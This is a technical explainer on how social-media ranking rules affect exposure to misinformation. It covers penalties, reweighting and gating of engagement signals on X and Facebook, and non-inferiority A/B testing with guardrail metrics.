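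Jakobsen and colleagues added an infection rate, the percentage of users who have recently engaged with false content. In their simulation, it averaged 47.6% with popularity-based recommendations, 40.5% with random ones and 26.3% when the algorithm matched items to users' interests. The researchers gave false items 1.5 times the initial engagement of true ones, which was bound to help them under a popularity ranking. They also had little published data, so they based settings such as the percentage of misinformation on their own impressions of social media. The order of the algorithms is therefore more informative than the percentages.

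## Limiting the side effect in the scoring rule

If a ranking change makes people see more misinformation, the platform can undo the change, but it loses whatever the change was meant to achieve. Or it can keep the change and alter the scoring rule so that false posts gain less from it. Engineers can change the weights, subtract a penalty from the scores of posts that are probably false, require posts to meet a condition before their scores count in full, or drop a signal from the score.

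### Four remedies for one rumour

In the invented feed of five posts, raising the weight on comments from 1 to 15 increased the false rumour's share of exposure from 17.6% to 32.9%. The accurate argument gained almost as much. The remedies affect the two posts very differently:

| Change to the scoring rule | False rumour | Accurate argument |
|---|---|---|
| None (comment weight of 15) | 32.9% | 27.7% |
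| Cut the comment weight to 8 | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| Cut the comment weight to 1 | 17.6% | 16.2% |
| Subtract 0.54 from the rumour's score | 17.6% | 34.0% |
| Halve the score of any post with less than a 3% chance of a comment | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Drop comments from the score | 11.5% | 11.5% |

Cutting the comment weight almost in half barely helps. To get the rumour back to 17.6% this way, the platform has to return the weight to 1, which undoes the whole change. Dropping comments from the score goes further, but the rumour and the argument then get equal exposure because people are equally likely to like them. Facebook used this remedy when it stopped counting the angry reaction.

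The penalty is the only remedy here that separates the two posts, but it requires the platform to know which one is false. It lowers the rumour's score from 0.96 to 0.42, equivalent to multiplying it by about 0.44.

The condition makes things worse, because the rumour attracts more comments than anything else in the feed. Requiring a reaction helps only if misinformation tends not to get that reaction.

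### The price of a limit

How large should a penalty be? Suppose a platform wants as much engagement as possible while keeping misinformation's share of exposure at or below k. As in the covariance formula, e is a post's share of exposure and m its label (1 for misinformation), and the score S measures the engagement expected from each view. The platform wants to maximise

ΣeS, subject to Σem ≤ k

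The standard method, due to Lagrange, replaces the limit with a price, λ, on each unit of misinformation above it:

ΣeS − λ(Σem − k) = Σe(S − λm) + λk

The last term is the same for every ranking, so only the sum of e(S − λm) matters. Since the top positions get the most views, this sum is largest when the platform sorts posts by

S − λm

The penalty on a false post is therefore λ, called the multiplier. The platform raises λ from zero until exposure to misinformation falls to k.

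Suppose that the five positions in the feed attract 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of views. With a comment weight of 15, the rumour starts at the top, and a larger λ pushes it down:

| λ | Rumour's position | Rumour's exposure | Average engagement score per view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | 1 | 40% | 0.754 |
| 0.15 to 0.46 | 2 | 30% | 0.739 |
| 0.46 to 0.58 | 3 | 15% | 0.670 |
| 0.58 to 0.69 | 4 | 10% | 0.641 |
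| Above 0.69 | 5 | 5% | 0.606 |

Moving the rumour from second place to third avoids 15 percentage points of exposure and lowers the average score by 0.069. Dividing 0.069 by 0.15 gives 0.46, the value of λ at which the platform is indifferent between the two positions. The multiplier λ is therefore the engagement given up per unit of misinformation avoided.

The first reduction in exposure lowers engagement only slightly, because the accurate argument, which takes the rumour's place, is nearly as engaging. Later reductions lower it more. If the limit is 20%, the platform sets λ at 0.46 and shows the rumour second to a third of users and third to the rest. Removing one more percentage point of exposure would then reduce engagement by about 0.7%.

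A platform can fix k and let λ vary, or fix λ and let exposure vary. If false stories surge before an election, fixing k increases the penalty, while fixing λ lets people see more misinformation. In 2020, Facebook insisted that fixes should not materially reduce MSI, which amounted to keeping λ close to zero.

### When the classifier misses

Platforms rarely know m for a new post, but they may have a classifier's estimate, q, of the probability that the post is misinformation. The penalty then becomes λq. The earlier classifier catches 80% of misinformation and wrongly flags 1% of other posts. In a feed where 2.5% of views are of misinformation, about 67% of the views it flags are of misinformation, so a flagged post should get a penalty of 0.67λ. An unflagged post still has about a 0.5% chance of being misinformation, but the resulting penalty is so small that it has almost no effect.

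This leaves the false posts that the classifier misses. Suppose the rumour in the five-post feed is two equal posts, each scoring 0.48 at a comment weight of 15, and the classifier catches one. Even if the platform removes that post, the other has 0.48 of the remaining 2.44 points, or 19.7% of exposure. That is still above 17.6%. It is also more than the 16.4% the missed post had before, because that post gains some of the removed post's exposure.

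A classifier would have to catch posts worth at least 56% of the rumour's total score to get back to 17.6% by demotion alone. With a weaker classifier, the platform would also have to change the weights. If it removes the post the classifier caught and cuts the comment weight to 8, the remaining post gets exactly 17.6%. Cutting the weight to 8 achieved little by itself in the table above.

False alarms do harm too. If the classifier flags both the rumour and the accurate argument, and the platform multiplies their scores by the same factor, it needs a factor of 0.31 instead of 0.44. The argument's exposure is then 14.9%, compared with 34.0% if the classifier had flagged only the rumour. These mistakes matter more when the demotion is stronger.

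### Counting later harm

A penalty based on one view can be too small, because showing a post today may bring it likes and shares that lift it tomorrow. Tabibian, Gomez and colleagues (2019), in *Consequential ranking algorithms and long-term welfare*, tried to include such later effects. Their method starts from an existing ranking system that chooses among possible rankings at random, with some more likely than others. It looks for a new system that does less harm over a whole sequence of rankings without straying far from the old one. If we set aside uncertainty about how users will react, the solution is

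new probability ∝ old probability × exp(−harm / φ)

where φ is the importance of staying close to the old system. So 1/φ plays the part of λ. If it equals 1, and one ranking would cause one more unit of harm than another, its odds against the other fall to 37% of what they were.

In a synthetic test, each post had either a 60% or a 10% probability of being misinformation, and the system had no data on which posts were false. As the penalty for harm rose, misinformation became rarer among the viral posts in the top three positions than among the other posts in those positions. That makes sense, since demoting a post that is about to spread prevents more harm.

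Tabibian and colleagues also tried the method on comments from Reddit's politics forum, starting from a newest-first ranking. The method reduced their measure of harm by up to 30% with little change to the original order. But the comments were historical, so the new rankings couldn't affect what anyone wrote next. The test therefore left out the feedback that the method was designed to handle.

### Criteria for choosing weights

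When a platform has no good classifier, it has to rely more on its choice of weights. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, propose judging each reaction by three criteria:

- Value-faithfulness is how much more often users react this way to posts they value than to posts they don't.
- Noisiness is how much error there is in predicting the reaction.
- Strategy-robustness is how hard it is for authors to provoke the reaction without making a better post.

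In their model, two producers compete for the top position in one user's feed. The weights that serve the user best are proportional to

value-faithfulness / variance of the prediction

If a "love" reaction is twice as value-faithful as a like, but its prediction has four times the variance, it should get half the like's weight. A platform that gave the most weight to the most meaningful reaction could therefore make its rankings worse by adding too much prediction error.

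In this model, strategy-robustness affects the producers but not the user. Both producers put the same effort into manipulation, so their efforts cancel out and are wasted. This result assumes that manipulation leaves the value of a post unchanged. If producers provoke comments by making things up, users have good reason to care how easily a reaction can be provoked.

Milli and colleagues tested the formula on links that people shared on Facebook in 2017. They assumed that a "love" reaction meant someone valued the link, and estimated the value of the other five reactions from how closely each correlated with "love". They then used each month's data to set weights for ranking the next month's links. Compared with Facebook's own weights, which counted an angry reaction five times as much as a like, the formula selected links with more user value, less misinformation (as judged by Facebook's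 fact-checking partners) and higher-quality publishers.

The gain in user value is partly built in, because the researchers chose the definition of value. The fall in misinformation is more impressive, because the formula did not include accuracy. But the test used the same ranking for everyone, covered only six reactions and held publishers' behaviour fixed. The result shows that better weights can reduce misinformation when the old ones reward a reaction that misinformation attracts.

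### X's weights in 2023 and 2026

On X, a preprint that Li and Gao released in September 2026 reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about changing weights. X is one of the few platforms where outsiders can try this, because it has published weights twice:

| Reaction | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| Quote (a repost with added text) | Not published | 5.0 |
| Repost | 1.0 | 1.0 |
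| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A predicted reply therefore counted as much as 10 predicted likes, down from 27. The 2023 rule also rewarded less visible reactions. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists a weight of 12.0 for a click through to a profile, and Bekavac and Mayer cite an analysis in which a reply that the post's author engaged with counted 150 times as much as a like.

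The 2026 values for reposts and likes come from an unofficial blog post, *X published the real rules of reach* (2026). It also lists weights of −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post. With these weights, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a report lowers a post's score by 0.234, which cancels out a 47% chance of a like. This penalty needs no fact-checkers, but users can also report true posts that they dislike.

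Published weights may not closely match those used in the live feed. Bekavac and Mayer note that outsiders can't confirm that a platform runs the code it discloses.

### Rebuilding X in a simulation

Li and Gao wanted to know what would happen to the same posts under a different scoring rule. They started with 40.3 million posts about the 2024 US election, published between May and November that year, when X was using the 2023 version of its algorithm. They labelled posts by checking their links against lists of low- and high-credibility publishers. This method labelled only 2.2% of the posts, 0.82% as low-credibility and 1.38% as high-credibility.

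The simulation then worked in three steps:

1. A neural network predicted how likely each post was to draw a reply, repost, like or quote, based on 18 features of the account, the post and the time.
2. A scoring rule combined the four predictions, using X's 2023 weights and an assumed weight of 2.0 for quotes. A post with the median score got about 101 simulated views, and others got more or fewer in proportion to their scores, up to 50,000.
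3. A random process turned views into reactions, so that most posts drew none and a few drew a great many.

The researchers compared the simulation with real data from X. Original posts received an average of 8.9 replies in the simulation and 8.2 on X, and average total engagement was 16.0 in the simulation and 17.9 on X. Neither difference was statistically significant, nor were the differences in the share of engagement that came from replies and the time at which replies peaked. The match on replies is weak evidence that the simulation is realistic, because the researchers had tuned it to real reply counts.

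A better test used the number of views that X itself recorded for 18,884 labelled posts. Low-credibility posts received 20.6% of views on X and 22.1% in the simulation. But the simulation spread views too evenly. The most viewed tenth of posts received 82.5% of views in the simulation and 98.1% on X.

The preprint's main measure, the credibility gap, is the average exposure of low-credibility posts minus that of high-credibility posts. Li and Gao describe any fall in this number as narrowing the gap. But the number was already negative, because the average low-credibility post in this comparison got only about a third as many views on X as the average high-credibility one. "Narrowing the gap" therefore means moving even more exposure towards credible sources, and "widening" it means moving exposure back towards low-credibility ones.

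### Why new weights did little

Li and Gao tried 2,083 ways of dividing the weight among the four reactions, and 74.3% of them widened the gap. This is probably because the simulated 2023 rule already gave replies, where credible sources have an advantage, 13.5 of the 17 points of weight. Most other ways of dividing the weight give less to replies and more to reactions that favour low-credibility posts.

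Dropping likes and reposts also helped little. They supplied only about a seventh of a low-credibility post's average score, so setting their weights to zero achieved 6.9% of the improvement from the preprint's preferred remedy. Putting all the weight on quotes achieved 74.6% of it but produced a very different feed. When the order of posts had to stay close to the original, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95, the best set of weights achieved 24.3%.

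X's 2026 weights made no clear difference in the simulation. They widened the gap by 0.8 views per post, with a standard error of 0.71. The covariance formula predicts that cutting the reply weight would help low-credibility posts, but X also gave quotes the same weight as replies, which has the opposite effect.

These results show that X's 2023 weights were already close to the best available for favouring credible publishers, at least among rules that produce a similar feed, but not that reweighting is useless in general. Facebook had more to gain because its old weights strongly rewarded the angry reaction.

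### The threshold gate

In a weighted sum, one reaction can replace another at a fixed rate, so under the 2023 weights 27 predicted likes always count as much as one predicted reply. Li and Gao call this engagement fungibility, and prove that any scoring rule with fixed exchange rates ranks posts in the same order as some weighted sum. A scoring rule can avoid this only if the value of a like depends on how likely people are to reply as well.

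Their preferred remedy does this with a gate that multiplies the usual score:

new score = S × 1 / (1 + exp(−(R − θ)/s))

R is the part of the score that comes from replies and quotes, θ is the threshold, and s sets how sharply the gate opens. A post with R equal to θ keeps half its score.

Two posts can both score 1.5 under the weighted sum when the first gets 1.25 of this from replies and quotes and the second gets 0.75. With θ = 1 and s = 0.5, the first keeps 62% of its score and ends at 0.93, while the second keeps 38% and ends at 0.57.

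In the simulation, 63% of low-credibility posts and 47% of high-credibility posts lost more than half their score. The benefits and costs depended on the threshold, with all changes measured against the ordinary weighted sum at the same total exposure:

| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 | θ = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in low-credibility posts' share of exposure | −2.9% | −5.0% | −7.0% | −8.1% | −8.2% |
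| Change in high-credibility posts' share of exposure | +2.3% | +3.9% | +5.5% | +6.4% | +6.5% |
| Change in expected engagement per view | +9.4% | +17.4% | +27.2% | +37.4% | +41.4% |
| Posts in the top fifth that stayed there | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.6% | 98.4% |

The changes in exposure are relative, and together they imply that low-credibility posts, which made up half of this sample, started with about 44% of exposure. A threshold of 1 would reduce that to about 42%, and a threshold of 2 to about 40%. The effect is modest, but useful for a simple change that needs no fact-checking.

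The gate's effect might also be smaller on X itself. The gate mostly reordered posts in the middle of the ranking and left the top tenth unchanged. Since nearly all real views go to a small proportion of posts, much of this reordering could be among posts that few people see.

A platform shouldn't expect the 17% gain in engagement seen in the simulation. Engagement rises there because the simulation distributes views in proportion to scores, and the gate gives a larger share to posts with high predicted engagement. A real feed that sorts posts by score already favours those posts strongly, and a limit can't increase the engagement of a feed that is already sorted to maximise it, as the derivation of λ shows.

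Requiring replies does not account for all of the improvement. Li and Gao also tested a placebo gate that required likes and reposts instead. The real gate reduced the credibility gap by 37.8 simulated views per post, and the placebo reduced it by 25.7, about two-thirds as much. Both gates favour posts with high predicted engagement, which posts from credible publishers tend to have. However, the two gates demoted different posts, and only the real one demoted posts for relying on likes and reposts.

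### What the simulation leaves out

The direction of the result was the same in 46 variations, including some with different prediction models and different ways of grouping the reactions. But the variations all share the same basic design.

Increasing the number of simulated users from 25,000 to 100,000 did not change the results, because each post's outcome depends only on its own score and predictions. The simulated users don't get bored or compare posts, and the prediction model doesn't learn from the new feed, so the results describe only the immediate effect.

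Authors don't adapt, although a gate would give them an obvious reason to. Li and Gao argue that the gate would be harder to manipulate than the weighted sum, because replies take more effort to fake than likes. That may be true of fake accounts, but an author can get real replies by posting something infuriating, as BuzzFeed's staff found on Facebook.

The labels are another limit, because they are based on ratings of publishers and cover only posts that link to a publisher on the lists. When the researchers mixed in unlabelled posts, the gate moved these up slightly on average, and nobody knows how many of them were false.

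### Do replies signal thought?

The case for the gate relies on a distinction from psychology between fast, automatic thinking and slow, effortful thinking. Li and Gao class likes and reposts as fast because they take one click, and replies and quotes as slow because people have to read the post and write something.

Some of their data fits this. Long posts and posts by well-established accounts drew relatively more replies, while posts in capital letters drew relatively more reposts. However, angry or disgusted language had the weakest association of the nine features they examined, and was linked to only slightly more reposts relative to replies. You would expect a stronger association if replies were a sign of calm reflection.

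People who make the effort to reply to a post have not necessarily thought carefully, and they may not be glad to have seen it. They often reply because they dislike the post, for example to insult its author or to correct a false claim. Li and Gao themselves cite a 2025 study which found that X's ranking amplified divisive content that users said they did not want. Replies may therefore be less value-faithful than their high weight in 2023 suggested, and may not be very strategy-robust.

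The preprint's own checks provide the strongest evidence against treating replies as a sign of accuracy. The researchers had a language model rate the claims in 400 labelled posts, without telling it how credible the linked sources were. The gate demoted the posts rated misleading slightly less than the others. The researchers then looked at 851 posts with Community Notes, X's crowd-sourced fact-checks, which rated 805 of the posts as misleading. These posts relied less on likes and reposts than similar posts without a note, so the gate would demote them slightly less too.

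The data doesn't show why. Readers may have been arguing with the false claims, or posts that start arguments may be more likely to get a note. In either case, the gate shifts exposure away from low-credibility publishers without singling out false claims. Li and Gao accept this and say they do not present the gate as a misinformation detector.

To reach the claims themselves, they combined the gate with a text classifier trained on the 400 rated posts. The classifier gives each post a value, g, which is close to 1 if the post looks fine and falls towards 0 the more misleading it looks. The combined rule is

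final score = gated score × g^η

where η controls how much the classifier counts. At η = 1, the rule demoted misleading posts but stopped demoting posts for relying on likes and reposts, because the posts that looked misleading tended to rely on them less. At η = 0.15, it did both.

A small η also limits the damage from false alarms. If the classifier wrongly gives an accurate post a g of 0.1, the post loses 90% of its score at η = 1 but only 29% at η = 0.15. A false post that correctly gets a g of 0.1 also loses only 29% at η = 0.15. With 400 examples, the combined rule is only a proof of concept, and the researchers estimate that a proper test would need ratings for a few thousand posts.

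## Testing a ranking change before launch

Simulations can help predict what a new scoring rule will do, but measuring its effect on a live feed requires a test on real users. The usual method is a randomised experiment, which technology companies call an A/B test. Software randomly assigns some users to the new ranking and others to the old one, and the team compares the two groups after a few weeks. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike in other respects, and outside events such as an election affect both.

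The team names at least one success metric, which it hopes to improve, such as the number of comments. Exposure to misinformation is a guardrail metric, which the change doesn't have to improve but must not worsen by more than a stated margin.

### Why "no significant increase" is weak evidence

Suppose that misinformation makes up 1% of what the average user sees, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across users. The standard deviation is larger than the average because most people see very little misinformation and a few see a lot. A team puts 5,000 users on the new ranking and compares them with 5,000 on the old one. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone tends to move the difference between the groups, is

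σ√(2/n) = 4 × √(2/5,000) = 0.08 points

In a one-sided test at the 5% level, an increase is significant only if it exceeds 1.645 standard errors, or 0.13 points. If the new ranking raises exposure by 0.1 points, a tenth more misinformation than before, the test has only a 35% chance of finding a significant increase. With 1,000 users in each group, the chance falls to 14%. If a team treats "no significant increase" as a pass, a ranking that increases exposure is therefore more likely to pass in a smaller test.

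In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) describe how Spotify decides whether to launch a change. They acknowledge that failing to find a deterioration provides no evidence that a metric is unharmed. Spotify still tests many metrics for deterioration, because these tests catch large problems and don't require anyone to choose a margin of acceptable deterioration.

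### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by presuming that the change does unacceptable harm unless the data rule that out. The team first chooses a margin, δ, the largest increase in exposure to misinformation it would accept. After the experiment, it adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimated increase to get an upper confidence bound. The change passes if this bound is below δ. A change whose true increase is δ or more passes at most 5% of the time.

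With a margin of 0.05 points, four experiments might turn out like this:

| Estimated increase | 90% confidence interval | Significant increase? | Shown to be within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.02 to 0.04 | No | Yes |
| 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 | No | No |
| 0.03 | 0.015 to 0.045 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.12 | Yes | No |

A 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end, so its upper end is the bound for a one-sided 5% test. The experiment in the second row found no significant increase, but exposure could have risen by 0.11 points, more than twice the margin. In the third row, exposure almost certainly rose, but by an amount the team had said it could accept.

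Medical researchers use the same test to check whether a lighter treatment is good enough. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. The trial's margin was 8 percentage points. The main outcome differed by 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9, so the treatment passed well within the margin.

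Choosing the margin is the hard part. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines it as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, and requires researchers to set it before they see the data. But the paper based its own margin, 2 points of accuracy, on the smallest difference its sample could detect. It advises using a smaller margin where mistakes would do more harm.

For misinformation, the team should first decide how much harm it is willing to risk, then work out how large a test it needs. A margin of 0.05 percentage points would have allowed about 950 million more views of misinformation on the roughly 1.9 trillion US views of Facebook posts in the first quarter of 2023. The margin applies to each launch separately, so ten launches that each used all of it would raise exposure from 1% to 1.5%.

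### How many users the test needs

The team wants a harmless change to have a good chance of passing. If the true effect is zero, the estimate will be below z₂ standard errors 80% of the time, where z₂ is 0.842. The change passes if the estimate plus z₁ standard errors is below δ, where z₁ is 1.645. For an 80% chance of passing, the margin therefore has to equal z₁ + z₂ standard errors:

δ = (z₁ + z₂) × σ√(2/n)

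Solving for n gives the number of users needed in each group:

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

With a standard deviation of 4 points and a margin of 0.05 points, the test needs 2 × 16 × 6.18 / 0.0025, or about 79,000 users per group. A margin of 0.01 points requires about 2 million per group, because dividing the margin by five multiplies the number of users by 25.

The formula assumes that the change has no effect on misinformation. If the change raises exposure by 0.02 points, which is still acceptable, the true effect is only 0.03 points below the margin. The team would then need about 220,000 users per group for the change to have the same chance of passing.

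A team can reduce these numbers by adjusting for what each user saw before the test, a technique called regression adjustment. If exposure in the month before the test has a correlation of 0.7 with exposure during the test, it explains 0.7², or 49%, of the variation between users. The 79,000 then falls to about 40,000.

Testing on more users makes a biased measurement more precise but does not remove the bias. In the earlier classifier example, a change in the mix of posts raised the measured share of misinformation by half a percentage point, although the true share had not changed. That error is ten times the margin.

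### Several guardrails at once

A ranking change can affect many values, so a team will usually want several guardrails. Spotify's rule is to launch a change only if:

- at least one success metric is significantly better;
- every guardrail metric passes its non-inferiority test;
- no metric is significantly worse;
- no check on the quality of the experiment fails.

Schultzberg and colleagues give an example of a change meant to increase the time people spend listening to music. Time spent on podcasts is the guardrail, in case music displaces podcasts.

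The third condition would block the change in the third row of the table above, where exposure rose significantly but stayed within the margin. Schultzberg and colleagues include the condition partly to protect against unnecessarily large margins.

One quality check is to compare the sizes of the groups. If the software is supposed to divide users evenly but the groups contain 79,000 and 77,000 people, the split is about five standard deviations from even, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The new ranking may be crashing on some phones, or the system may be failing to record some of the people who leave. Either problem would make the groups differ in ways that random assignment was supposed to prevent.

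Statisticians normally require stronger evidence from each test when they run several, because every extra test is another chance of a lucky result. This applies to success metrics, since improving any one of them can justify a launch. With five success metrics, each should be tested at a significance level of 1% instead of 5%. Guardrails don't need this correction, because a change must pass all of them. A change that breaches one guardrail can get through only if it passes that test by luck, and adding more guardrails doesn't make this more likely.

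Adding guardrails makes a test more likely to block a good change. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, its chance of passing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or less than 11%. Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by dividing the acceptable risk of blocking a good change among the tests. With G guardrails and an overall risk of 20%, each guardrail is allowed a risk of 20%/(G + 1), and the remaining share goes to the success metrics.

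Applied to the misinformation example, with a margin of 0.05 points, the correction gives these sample sizes:

| Number of guardrails | Chance that all pass if each has 80% power | Power needed for each | Users per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 110,000 |
| 5 | 33% | 96.7% | 155,000 |
| 10 | 11% | 98.2% | 179,000 |

These numbers apply if the other guardrails are as hard to measure, relative to their margins, as misinformation is. Going from one guardrail to ten requires only about 60% more users, which is manageable if the team plans for it. In a simulation with five success metrics and five guardrails, all independent, Spotify's rule approved 26% of good changes without corrections and 86% with them.

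Schultzberg and colleagues say that experimenters hesitate to make a metric a guardrail if it would require too large a sample. Misinformation is likely to be left out for this reason, since it is rare and varies so much between users, but leaving it out doesn't reduce the risk.

The reasoning about significance levels assumes that the team tests only one change. If the team tests 20 candidate rankings that each raise misinformation by exactly the margin, and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) studies this kind of choice among candidates. It evaluates methods by how often the changes they select violate the guardrail, and tests a method that can select none of the candidates.

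### The most exposed users

Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found that exposure to misinformation is highly concentrated, so a change can pass the overall test while the most exposed users see considerably more of it. Suppose misinformation averages 20% of what a heavily exposed 2.5% of users see, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and about 0.5% of what everyone else sees. These numbers are consistent with the overall average of 1% and standard deviation of 4 points. If the new ranking raises the heavily exposed group's average from 20% to 21.5%, the overall average rises by less than 0.04 points, which is within the margin.

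Heavily exposed users therefore need their own guardrail. A margin of 1 point for this group is the same proportional increase as 0.05 points for all users. The formula gives 2 × 225 × 6.18 / 1, or about 2,800 heavily exposed users in each arm of the experiment. A random sample of 79,000 would contain only about 2,000 of them, so the team should deliberately enrol more.

The team running the test should use records from before it began to identify the users who see the most misinformation. If the team instead picked the users who saw the most during the test, the new ranking could affect who was in the group, and the comparison would no longer be between similar people.

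### The chronological-feed experiment

Guess and colleagues' 2020 comparison of chronological and ordinary feeds shows why a team should check several values even if a change achieves its main purpose. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) explains that the researchers recruited US adults in August through invitations at the top of their Facebook and Instagram feeds. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, and participants could complete five surveys.

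The chronological feed had these effects on Facebook:

| What people saw | Effect of the chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Political content | Up 15.2% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | Up 68.8% |
| Uncivil content | Down by almost half |
| Content from politically like-minded sources | Down from 53.7% to 48.1% |
| Content from sources on the other side | Down from 20.7% to 18.7% |

The first two figures come from Kelly's *Chronological feeds won't fix platform polarization, new Meta-backed research suggests*, and the rest from Iyer. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports that political and untrustworthy content increased on Instagram too, but Iyer says the change in untrustworthy content was not statistically significant.

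A platform that tested a chronological feed to make conversations more civil would have seen a large improvement in its success metric, but a guardrail on misinformation would have stopped the launch. The platform could instead combine all its metrics into a single score, but the verdict would then depend on the weights. The chronological feed is worse overall if a 1% change in untrustworthy content counts as much as a 1% change in uncivil content, but better if incivility counts twice as much. A single score can help in choosing among acceptable changes, but it would allow a large enough improvement in civility to offset any increase in misinformation.

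The experiment could detect such a large effect with far fewer users than a platform would need to approve a small change. If the experiment had split its about 23,000 Facebook participants into two equal groups, and exposure had the standard deviation of 4 points used above, the smallest margin it could have tested with 80% power would have been about 0.13 points.

People using the chronological feed also spent substantially less time on the platforms. The untrustworthy share of their feeds rose by more than two-thirds, but the number of untrustworthy posts they saw rose by less. If they had viewed 41% fewer posts, the number would not have risen. Some of the lost time went to competitors. Iyer reports that time spent rose by 36% on TikTok and 20% on YouTube, but the experiment didn't measure exposure to misinformation on either.

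The researchers suggested that political attitudes may not have changed because the experiment was short and participants still saw posts from friends whose own feeds used the ordinary ranking. Participants also had to volunteer. In the companion experiment that removed reshares, only 1.3% of people who saw the invitation consented, and the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average US user. The researchers weighted their results to make them more representative, but this could adjust only for differences they had measured.

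A more recent experiment also found effects in different directions. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to rerank desktop users' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds. They assigned 9,386 people to one of five new rankings or to the ordinary feed for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Each new ranking promoted or added material such as reliable news or posts that might appeal to both parties.

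The researchers named ten outcomes in advance and pooled the results for the five rankings. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell slightly, by 0.027 standard deviations, but people also reported fewer positive experiences. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. They found no effects on well-being or news knowledge, but this doesn't prove that any one ranking is safe, because pooling can hide harm done by one of the five. A platform considering one of these rankings would still need to set a margin for each outcome and test that ranking separately.

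### The dispute over the comparison feed

Bagchi and colleagues objected that Facebook had changed the control group's ranking partway through the experiment with 63 emergency election measures, which it called "break glass" measures. Guess and colleagues did not report these measures.

*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the measures, using a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. Facebook demoted news publishers with low quality scores and users who repeatedly posted claims that fact-checkers had rated false. It also demoted posts containing keywords related to voter fraud, but stopped doing so on 30 November. It stopped demoting repeat offenders in December, then brought both measures back after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. So the control group's ranking probably changed more than once during the experiment.

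Guess and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which is equivalent to the 68.8% increase from ranked to chronological. Bagchi and colleagues estimated a fall of around 24% after the election and concluded that the emergency measures could account for a considerable part of the difference between the two feeds.

The letter's figures suggest that the measures probably don't explain the whole difference between the feeds. If the measures had cut untrustworthy content by 24% throughout the experiment and had no effect on chronological feeds, the ranked feed's untrustworthy share without them would have been 0.591/0.76, or about 78% of the chronological feed's, which is still 22% lower. Only 51 of the experiment's 91 days fell on or after election day, and the measures would have had to cut the untrustworthy share by about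 73% during those days to explain the whole difference.

This calculation is only a rough guide, because the letter covered only links that people had shared at least 100 times and used a different method to classify sources from the one in the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues also point out that election misinformation may have surged after the vote, in which case the measures could have prevented more misinformation than the 24% fall suggests.

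In their reply, Guess and colleagues stood by their process and results. According to Jackson, they noted their earlier caution that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. They had also acknowledged in their original article that a different ranking system might have given different results. This is a good defence of the experiment as a comparison of the feeds people had in late 2020. But a general caution did not tell readers interested in Facebook's ordinary ranking that the company had changed it, which those readers needed to know.

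Guess and colleagues had registered their plans in advance, but Facebook had no obligation to register changes to its algorithm. Outside researchers may never learn the dates and effects of most of the 63 measures. A team inside a platform can avoid this problem by logging every other change that affects either group. If an emergency forces a major change during a test, the team can analyse the periods before and after it separately, although each will have less data.

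### When the guardrail result is inconclusive

Suppose the team tests a higher weight on comments with 79,000 users per group and a margin of 0.05 points for misinformation. Comments clearly increase. The estimated increase in misinformation is 0.03 points, which is below the margin, but the upper confidence bound is above it, so the guardrail result is inconclusive.

*AgentX* (2026) describes AI agents that develop and test changes to commercial recommender systems. Each experiment gets a verdict of keep, extend or discard. A severe drop in a guardrail metric blocks the change, while a moderate one sends it to human reviewers. This is meant to avoid discarding good changes because of noisy results.

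That is sensible as long as the reviewers can't simply approve the launch because the objective improved. Facebook's managers had strong reasons to protect engagement in 2020, and Jackson reports that the company dropped some of its emergency changes to groups after an internal study found a high trade-off between harm reduction and group growth. A workable rule for an inconclusive result would be:

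1. **Keep the old ranking** for everyone outside the test. The improvement in the objective doesn't count as evidence about misinformation.
2. **Extend the test once**, to a size chosen before it began. Because the change now has two chances to pass, use a significance level of 2.5% each time, which keeps the total risk of wrongly passing a harmful change to 5% or less.
3. **Launch only if the upper bound falls below the original margin**, both for all users and for the most exposed group, and the other launch conditions still hold.
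4. **Otherwise, weaken the change or add a penalty for probable misinformation**, then run a new test. If the change is no longer worth making in that form, drop it.

At the 2.5% level, the upper bound in this example is 0.069 points. If the true increase is 0.03, the team would need about 630,000 users per group for an 80% chance of passing. Halving the increase in the comment weight should roughly halve the side effect, as the covariance formula predicts for small changes, which would reduce the number needed to about 205,000 users per group.

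## Finding side effects that build up after launch

A ranking change can pass every guardrail test and still leave people seeing more misinformation a year later. A test lasting a few weeks can't detect very small losses and misses effects on people outside the test group. It also misses most changes in what authors post, because they have little reason to adapt until most of their readers are on the new ranking.

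### Small losses that add up

Suppose a platform launches 100 ranking changes over two years, and each one raises misinformation's share of views by 0.2%. If the share starts at 1%, the first launch takes it to 1.002%, which nobody would notice. But 1.002¹⁰⁰ is about 1.22, so after all 100 launches the share is about 22% higher than at the start.

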